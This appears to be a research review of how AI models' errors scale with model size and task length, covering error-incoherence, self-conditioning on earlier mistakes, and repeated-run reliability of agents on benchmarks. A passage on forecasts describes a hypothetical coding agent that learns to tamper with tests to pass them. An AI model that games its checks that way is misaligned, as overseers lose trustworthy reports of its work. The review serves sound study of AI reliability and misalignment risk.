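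In the test, each model started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each. The software added each predicted step to the current position before the model predicted the next, so an early mistake affected the rest of the path. Bias measures how far the average end point lies from the minimum, and variance measures how far the end points scatter around their average. Both fell as the models grew, but bias fell much faster. Error-incoherence also rose along the path for every model. In the smaller models, it levelled off once they stalled and could no longer follow the correct path.

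Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long, coherent sequences of actions. However, all the variance in this experiment comes from the different starting points. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs from the same point take the same path.

A model could therefore make one systematic mistake and still have a high error-incoherence. Suppose it always stops slightly short of the minimum. Each path then ends on the side it came from, so the errors from opposite sides mostly cancel. The average end point is close to the minimum, and nearly all the error counts as variance.

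The design also tends to give models that imitate the optimiser well a high error-incoherence. The reference optimiser takes steps of fixed length, so it keeps stepping across the minimum instead of settling there. Its position after 2,048 steps depends on its starting point. If the starting points lie symmetrically around the minimum, these small errors cancel in the average, and a perfect copy of the optimiser would have an error-incoherence close to 1. This effect follows from the set-up, but Hägele and colleagues do not discuss it. It could explain more of the trend the closer the larger models come to copying the optimiser perfectly.

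### The survey

The third piece of evidence is Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey of 14 subjects. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five subjects, one of whom had also listed the organisms, ranked all 60 entities by intelligence. Another six ranked them by coherence, described in the instructions as how well a single consistent goal accounts for the entity's behaviour. No one did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the subjects his hypothesis.

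In a survey by Sohl-Dickstein, one group of subjects ranked machine-learning models, living creatures and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The subjects largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. They were also few, had similar backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, and knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. He called the survey a pilot and suggested that more intelligent entities may only seem less coherent because their aims are harder for people to understand.

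The survey shows how a small group of researchers thinks about intelligence and coherence, but it did not measure anyone's errors. Hägele and colleagues reverse the coherence ranks and label them "error-incoherence", although the ranks do not measure a share of variance. RobertM calls it "unserious" to report them beside the experiments. The ranks provide no evidence about how errors change with model size.

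### How the two sides read the size results

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller ones "in several settings". RobertM considers this a selective summary, because coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. He accepts the optimiser and Gemma 3 as exceptions, but thinks the rises in incoherence for Qwen3 look like noise.

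Sohl-Dickstein replied under the post that the count depends on how much weight each experiment gets. In the summary figure for model size, the survey and the optimiser both show a clear rise in incoherence, and only the Qwen3 results are mixed. He concluded, more modestly, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors on a fixed task more coherent, whereas the effect of task length is extremely robust. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues likewise calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

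That wording fits the evidence better than the abstract does. The two settings where error-incoherence clearly rises with model size are a set of opinions and an artificial task with a different kind of variance. Among the language models, error-incoherence falls with size on easier questions, and any rise occurs only on the hardest ones. The results support the claim that making a model larger does not reliably make its errors on hard questions more consistent, but they are too noisy to show that larger models generally become less consistent.

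Sohl-Dickstein also argues that more capable models will make less consistent errors overall because they will take on longer and more complex tasks. This assumes that people give models harder work as fast as the models improve. A better model might need only a few direct steps for a task that takes a current model hours of trial and error, and the length results would then give no reason to expect less consistent errors on that task.

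### What follows for far more capable systems

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and causes a meltdown.

RobertM thinks the experiments provide almost no evidence about such systems. He argues that a small model that misses the minimum because it cannot follow the path lacks ability, which is different from having a tendency to pursue something else. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the distinction confused him, since inability can itself cause a tendency, and asked whether RobertM meant intention. RobertM's point is sound for the optimiser experiment. The training data contained only the correct objective, so the fall in bias as the models got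 better at the task does not show what would happen to a wrong goal in a model that had learned one.

Sohl-Dickstein's broader defence is that measured trends are a better guide than thought experiments. Power laws for a model's total error have often held from toy systems up to very capable ones, and he expects laws for bias and variance, the two parts of that error, to be similarly useful. He also notes that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no meaningful effort to change how it divides between the two. Progress on long tasks therefore doesn't contradict his view, because a model can fail less often while its remaining failures become more varied. But the measured trend changes direction with the difficulty of the questions, so extending it to a future system requires knowing which direction will apply to that system's work.

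The two sides also argue from theory. Hägele and colleagues write that a language model is not an optimiser by nature, and that only a tiny fraction of possible systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM objects that only a tiny fraction write grammatical English either, yet training produces systems that do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says his point was that developers have to work for every useful property, including coherence. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that consistent pursuit of a goal will be harder to train than other abilities.

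One commenter under RobertM's post gave a better reason to connect variance with the risk of a wrong goal. The commenter argued that a highly capable system with a wrong goal should usually find the best action for that goal and take it every time, and so fail consistently. Varied failures would then be evidence against such a goal. The commenter still considered the paper extremely weak evidence on this question. Another commenter replied that the best strategy is sometimes to act randomly, as in many games, so a system can vary its behaviour while pursuing one goal.

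Hägele and colleagues describe a case in which their forecast would fail. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. As the model becomes more capable, the first part and the variance can both shrink towards zero, but the second part stays, because a better model only follows the flawed objective more closely. For example, a coding agent whose training rewards it for passing tests might learn to tamper with the tests, and a more capable agent might do so every time. Error-incoherence would then fall towards zero as the model improved. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind, so their results on model size do not show how soon such errors would come to dominate.

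## Why do mistakes build up over a long task?

A long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so a model that rarely errs on a single step can still fail most tasks that take hundreds of steps. Models also become less accurate as a task goes on, partly because their own earlier mistakes are in the context. These two effects explain why long tasks fail more often, but it is less clear that they explain why the failures also become less consistent.

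### A small error rate over many steps

Step accuracy, p, is the probability that a model does a single step of a task correctly. Assume that p is the same at every step, that one step's outcome does not affect the next, and that any mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times:

success after t steps = pᵗ

The horizon length, H, is the task length at which the success rate falls to a stated level, s. Setting pᵗ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

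H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Success after 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula to show that small gains in step accuracy can matter a great deal. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. Tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it is not.

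The same arithmetic applies to larger units of work. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) uses tasks made up of consecutive segments that an agent completes in a computer terminal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, 47% of Sonnet's runs and 16% of GLM's had no failures. These averages are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power gives the six-segment results by construction. They show how a modest gap grows, but not whether accuracy stays constant from one segment to the next.

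### A task with nothing to plan

Most long tasks test several abilities at once. An agent booking a flight has to decide what to compare, know what the fares and conditions mean, and carry out the comparison without losing track. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the last ability, which they call execution, so they designed a task that supplies the plan and the knowledge.

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total, and replies with the new total. If the total is 40 and the next word has the number −45, the correct reply is −5. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge. The main experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 100 sequences of words each. The models had to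 answer without reasoning first.

Sinha and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of sequences with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share in which the latest addition is right, even if the total was already wrong, so a mistake counts only in the turn where it happens.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best of them, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Falling to 50% by turn 15 implies an average step accuracy of about 95.5%. Turn accuracy also declined over the sequence, which contradicts the assumption that p is constant. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

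Models could do each operation on its own, looking up numbers or adding two given numbers, almost without error for many turns. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. Some of the failures were answers in the wrong format, at a rate of around 10%. Qwen3-8B had more of these because it often wrote out the addition where only the result belonged.

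Another experiment, in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), also suggests that the number of steps matters. Models had to keep track of a situation through a series of changes, and their accuracy fell as the changes added up. When the models instead started from the situation that the early changes would have produced, their accuracy improved, even though that starting situation was more complex. The complexity of the situation therefore cannot fully explain the decline.

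### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every history had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy between conditions came from the mistakes. When the history contained no mistakes, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 came from the longer context.

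Both causes contributed. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no wrong answers, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, self-conditioning.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer, but their size did not reduce the effect of earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers in the history rose.

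Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the way language models learn. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a wrong total is more likely to follow a conversation full of wrong totals. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, which may be why larger models self-condition too. The experiment shows that the earlier mistakes cause the loss of accuracy, but it does not test this explanation.

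Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures depend on their judgement of what counts as self-conditioning, and an agent may instead repeat a mistake because it has no better method.

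*Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into a model's own earlier turns and compared its accuracy on each problem with and without them. For GPT-4.1 on spatial puzzles, the rank correlation between the two was 0.13 after two wrong answers, so its normal accuracy on a puzzle barely predicted its accuracy after the wrong answers. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that these models kept more of their usual strengths.

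### How far reasoning helps

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

There are two possible reasons why earlier mistakes did not affect the reasoning models, and the experiment does not separate them. The first is that these models receive extra training that rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The second is that the models may have ignored the old mistakes, since the software removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the history and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned about a new turn. Trimming the history also helped models that did not reason, which fits the second reason. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop self-conditioning.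 Telling models to check their previous total did not stop it either, because they sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

Reasoning protects models less reliably on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and asked for a new solution. Across 11 models and eight problem sets, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that had seemed immune in the running-sum task, but on ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 65% to 41% after one wrong solution and to 30% after two. The strongest models lost much less. On 13 problems from the 2025 competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%, and on some of the other problem sets their accuracy did not fall.

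Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, their new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made without seeing it. Reasoning may have protected the models in the running-total experiment but not in this one because a running total can be recalculated from the words and the dictionary, whereas a hard problem requires an idea, which a model can take from the wrong solution. Cheng and colleagues mostly used solutions written by other models, so their main results show the effect of mistakes in the context in general, not specifically of a model's own mistakes.

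Reasoning also lets a model carry out far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not manage more than six words. These are the 2025 results for four leading models with reasoning:

| Model | Steps in one reply | Step accuracy implied by the formula |
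|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The last column is calculated from the formula and assumes that the models never corrected a mistake. On that assumption, GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude Sonnet 4 comes from a difference of only 0.04 percentage points per step.

No one appears to have published the same test for models from 2026. The closest newer figures are in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which measures how far models can keep track of a changing state. GPT-5 scores only 275 there, so the scores can't be compared with the step counts above. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 131 to 328 and GPT-5.4's from 4 to about 300, though the figure of 300 is very uncertain, with an interval from 8 to 950. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46 with and without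 reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the newer models, at 550.

### Mistakes that models recover from

The formula assumes that every mistake is fatal, which makes it too pessimistic for many tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning into an error, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. It reached a wrong answer in 28% of cases. In 27% it corrected the error, and in the other 45% it arrived at the right answer without correcting it. (An automatic rule for sorting the outcomes put the wrong answers at 43%, before a judge model's assessment lowered the figure.)

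If only 28% of mistakes spoiled the result, a model with 99% step accuracy would see its chance of success fall to 50% after about 250 steps instead of 69. This is only illustrative because the experiment introduced a single error into questions the model could already solve.

An agent may have no such chance to recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the conversation. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person, and later reasoning could not unsend the message.

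Mistakes can also make the task longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the number of steps, t, is not fixed in advance. A failed attempt adds steps, each of which can go wrong, and leaves another mistake in the context. This is one reason an unusually long run may be a sign that something has gone wrong.

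### From mistakes to inconsistent errors

These results explain why accuracy falls on long tasks. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from differences between runs, needs a further explanation. A natural explanation is that an early random slip changes the context for every later step, so two runs that started alike produce different results.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on a SWE-bench Verified task, which was to add a function to the web framework Django. Both runs used a setting meant to make the output repeatable, though small computational differences still occur. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run planned to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched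 the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, the first difference usually came within the first 1% of the text. They infer that variance grows as runs get longer, but they did not measure this. Early differences alone are also weak evidence, because two successful runs will differ in wording just as early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that 60% of first differences in agents' tool use came within the first two steps, and that ambiguous instructions affected consistency more than the choice of model did. Some of this early variation therefore comes from different reasonable readings of the task rather than from mistakes.

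*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested whether early differences between runs affect the result. Four models each attempted 100 tasks, ten times per task. Agreement among a model's runs on their second action hardly predicted whether its most common answer would be right. Prediction scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Django runs show that a small early difference can decide an outcome, but these scores suggest that most do not.

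Self-conditioning gives a more specific reason why results differ between runs. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% afterwards. Over 100 steps it makes 4.3 mistakes on average, but 37% of its runs contain none. A model that errs on 4.3% of steps throughout has the same average, but only about 1% of its runs contain no mistakes. The first model's mistakes are concentrated in some runs, so its results vary far more between runs. Sinha and colleagues showed that mistakes in the context cause further mistakes, but they did not measure whether these make the final results of repeated runs less consistent.

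Compounding mistakes do not automatically raise error-incoherence. On a pass/fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so if the pass rate is pᵗ, error-incoherence falls as the task gets longer. On SWE-bench, however, Hägele and colleagues found that it rises with task length. This rise can be explained if some tests fail in every run, however short the task is, because the agent has misunderstood something. In the invented example below, 10% of the tests always fail and the agent passes each of the others with probability 0.99ᵗ.

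| Steps | Pass rate on the other tests | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

On short tasks, most of the error comes from the misunderstanding and is the same in every run. Longer tasks add accidental failures, which differ between runs. When tasks are long enough, accidents are so frequent that nearly every test fails in nearly every run, and the failures look consistent again. This final drop in inconsistency would be smaller on tasks with many answer options, because the wrong answers could still differ from one another.

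A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* made a similar argument, calling the finding "trivially obvious" because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and there is no reason for consistent misalignment to increase too. The example supports this for moderate lengths but also shows that the rise can reverse. No published study appears to have looked for this reversal.

### Correction and the rarity of optimisers

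Hägele and colleagues tested no mechanism, but one reason they give to expect their finding is that variance accumulates over a run unless something actively corrects it. Averaging several attempts is one way to correct it, but an agent that acts in the world often cannot go back and try again.

Consistent errors also accumulate, and can do so faster than random ones. Suppose each step moves the result off target by 0.1 on average, always in the same direction, with independent random scatter of variance 1. After t steps the variance is t and the squared bias is (0.1t)². Both equal 100 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps the variance is 10,000 and the squared bias is 1,000,000, so error-incoherence (variance as a share of total error) is about 0.01. Accumulation explains why variance grows, but variance becomes a larger share of the error only if squared bias grows more slowly.

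Hägele and colleagues use the theory of dynamical systems to argue that few possible systems optimise a fixed goal. A dynamical system is anything whose next state depends on its present one according to a rule, such as a swinging pendulum. A language model is a dynamical system because each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. Optimisers have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means that a system chosen at random would practically never be one. Hägele and colleagues add that more capable models have more possible states and actions, which makes them harder to hold to a single goal.

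RobertM called the argument vacuous and left the refutation to the language model Claude Opus 4.5, whose reply he quoted. The comparison with systems that write grammatical English comes from that reply. Claude's main point was that developers do not choose systems at random, because training deliberately pushes systems towards useful, goal-directed behaviour. The rarity of optimisers among all conceivable systems is therefore weak evidence about the systems that training produces. This leaves the claim that coherent optimisers take considerable effort to build, an effort AI companies are making.

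The argument also does not show that a system without a goal will be inconsistent. A clock does not optimise anything, but it behaves the same way every time, and if it runs slow, its error is all bias. The rarity of optimisers does not explain why errors should become less consistent as a run gets longer, either. That depends on whether small differences between runs shrink or grow. They can shrink, as when marbles released at slightly different points in a bowl come to rest in the same place, or grow, as when marbles released near the top of a ridge end up far apart. In the running-sum task, self-conditioning makes runs diverge and reasoning removes that effect, so the way a model is trained and used can change whether differences between its runs shrink or grow.

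## How much do results vary when an agent repeats a long task?

In a large set of repeated runs, most combinations of model and task gave the same result every time, usually failure. But an agent that completes a long task once may still fail it on the next attempt. Average success falls as tasks get longer, and the size of the drop varies widely between kinds of work. It is harder to tell whether the risk of failure also changes during a task, because the long and short tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty as well as length.

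### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most agent benchmarks report success in one run (pass@1), the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt. Success in all of k runs (passᵏ) is the share it completes k times out of k. If p is the chance that the agent completes a given task, and its runs are independent, then over a set of tasks

success in one run = mean of p

success in all k runs = mean of pᵏ

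The gap between the success rate in one run and the rate in all runs depends on how much p differs from task to task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites GPT-4o's results on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in one run, but only 25% in all eight runs. If p had been 0.61 on every task, it would have completed about 2% in all eight. If it had completed the same 61% of tasks every time, both rates would have been 61%. The actual 25% falls between these two cases, so GPT-4o was dependable on only some of the tasks.

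Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical work such as checking invoices or updating course pages, provides a larger set of repeated runs. Each task takes about 20 turns of tool use. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed runs in which 22 models, most of them from 2025, each attempted 108 tasks three times. Results from five of the models show how far the measures can differ.

| Model | Success in one run | In at least one of three | In all three |
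|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.5% | 57.4% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (thinking) | 35.2% | 54.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 43.5% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.9% | 33.0% | 5.7% |
| o3 | 18.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% |

DeepSeek completes more tasks than GPT-5.1 in a single run, but when each task is run three times, GPT-5.1 succeeds all three times on more tasks. DeepSeek would be better for someone who can recognise a good result and try again, while GPT-5.1 is safer for work that nobody checks.

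Lee counted 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs each. The model failed every time in 65.0% of them, succeeded every time in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. Lee does not compute error-incoherence, but it can be estimated from these counts. For a pair with mixed results, the unbiased estimate of the variance, p(1 − p), is 1/3. Averaged over all pairs, the variance is 0.075 and the error is 0.764, so error-incoherence is about 0.10, and reliable failure accounts for the rest of the error.

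Despite that low figure, models were often inconsistent on tasks they were able to complete. In 64% of the 801 pairs where the model succeeded at least once, it also failed at least once. As on SWE-bench, failures count as the same result even when their causes are unrelated.

### Duration matters more for some kinds of work

Khanal and colleagues designed their benchmark to vary task length. It has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four groups by the time a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten openly available models attempted each task three times with a memory aid and three times without, producing 23,392 completed runs.

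Without the memory aid, the average single-run success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues also measured partial credit as the weighted share of each task's subtasks that the agent completed correctly.

| Partial credit, mean of ten models | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
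| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much work an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, because the agent can read and convert the files in bulk. A software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two rows.

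The paper defines its "reliability decay curve" as success in all k runs at each task duration, but the curves it publishes show success in one run and partial credit. These curves show that agents do worse on longer tasks, but not whether an agent's repeated runs of the same task agree less when the task is longer. The software also stopped runs that used more than 120,000 tokens of input or kept repeating the same call, which may have prevented some successes on the longest tasks.

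Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks, and they assume that tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours have four times as many steps as those. A constant error rate would then give a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed only 22%. The conclusion depends on the assumed number of steps. If the longer tasks had ten times as many, the predicted rate would be 6%, and the model would have beaten it.

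The paper's "variance amplification factor" measures how much success rates differ between tasks, not how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task. It is the variance of success rates across tasks in the two longer groups, divided by the variance in the two shorter groups. The four strongest models scored between 2.37 and 2.60, and the other six between 0.26 and 1.26. An agent that always completes the same 95% of short tasks and the same 80% of long ones would score 0.16/0.0475, or 3.4, although its repeated runs never differ. Conversely, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every long task would have no variance across long tasks, even though its repeated runs would differ as much as possible.

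The factor mostly reflects average success. If an agent always succeeded or always failed at each task, the variance across tasks would be q(1 − q), where q is the average success rate. Applying this formula to the published success rates gives a factor of 1.26 for Qwen3 32B, the same as the paper reports, and 2.35 for GLM-4.5 Air, against a reported 2.37. Strong models have high factors because they succeed at nearly all short tasks but at fewer long ones. Khanal and colleagues recognise the link with ability and call a high factor a "capability signature". They explain it by saying that these models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, but that does not follow from variance across tasks.

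They also report that the best models "melt down" most often, with DeepSeek V3 doing so in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. Their test flags a run when the entropy of the tools used in a window of five calls exceeds 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools. An agent stuck repeating one call would have an entropy of zero and would not be flagged, so the test may be detecting varied work rather than collapse.

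### Consistency has improved less than accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency by running 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The study excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

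The outcome score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the score falls as the variance between runs, p(1 − p), rises. Error-incoherence divides this variance by the error, so it can rise even when the variance falls.

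The measure of path consistency compares how often each type of action occurs in a pair of runs, and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. The measure of consistency in resource use compares the spread of quantities such as money, time and number of calls with their averages.

Outcomes were only modestly consistent, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use similar types of action in each run but in a different order. The computing resources they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

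Their overall reliability score averages consistency, resistance to disturbances, and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. It rose only slightly over two years of releases, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration (whether agents that claim 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time) improved noticeably, but consistency improved little.

Part of this lag comes from the formula. When a model's chance of solving a task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of accuracy. A model that begins to solve tasks it always used to fail will normally become less consistent before it becomes more so. The test settings could also lower newer models' scores, because the researchers set the randomness of the output to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this and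 ran at their default settings. The results support the claim that models have become more accurate without becoming dependably repeatable, but they are weaker evidence that companies have made no progress on consistency at a given level of accuracy.

### How successful and failed runs come apart

Lee compared each model's successful and failed runs on the same Toolathlon task to find out what goes wrong in the failures. Comparing runs this way removes differences in ability and task difficulty. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the model being scored. A run's adherence to this usual path is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list.

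Successful runs had an adherence 0.06 higher on average (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). The difference is statistically clear but modest, and the successful runs adhered more closely in only 60% of the mixed pairs. The gap also appeared late in the runs. It was 0.012 at the halfway point, too small to distinguish from zero, and grew to 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end (in a slightly smaller sample). A call to a tool outside the list raised the chance that the next call would also be outside it by 23 percentage points. Lee concludes that failing runs drift gradually from the usual path, and that each departure makes another more likely.

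In one example, GLM-4.6 had to create a project milestone on GitHub. Two runs chose the same tools for the first five steps. One completed the task at the sixth step. The other fetched a web page instead, made another 32 unusual calls, and ended without writing the required file.

Lee presents drift as the cause of failure, which assumes that the random choices that make a run drift don't also affect its success in some other way. Independent runs from the same starting point guarantee only that no run begins with better prospects. For example, an agent might misread a file, get puzzling results, and try one extra tool after another to resolve them. The misreading would then have caused both the failure and the drift. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference between runs could be responsible and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back to the usual tools midway.

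The gap could also appear late even if the mistake came early, because adherence depends only on the names of the tools. An agent that searches the wrong folder with the right tool still appears to be on the path. In the two Django runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared, the decisive difference was how widely the agent searched, which a list of tool names might not show. Unusual calls may also cluster because an unusual but valid method takes several of them.

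Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-adherence third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise the success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs adhere as closely as successful ones do. But a restarted run should do only as well as an average run, and the average success rate in the mixed pairs was 49%, so a gain of about 4 or 5 points seems more plausible than 9.

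### Does each minute of work carry the same risk?

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

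Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in the compounding formula, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon:

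ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

By the same reasoning, the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Their ratio, 0.25, was close enough to the predicted 0.32 for such noisy data. Ord found that exponential curves fitted the results about as well as METR's curves did, with one fewer parameter, but he did not test this formally.

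Later results fit a constant risk of failure less well. On METR's older task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. With constant risk, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and it would have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%.

Horizon estimates depend on the tasks and the analysis. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes the original task set, TH1.0, from the larger TH1.1. When METR (2026) switched to TH1.1 in January, its estimates rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

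Estimates for newer models are even less certain, because these models complete most of the tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, 2026). That warning applies to TH1.1, but the November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

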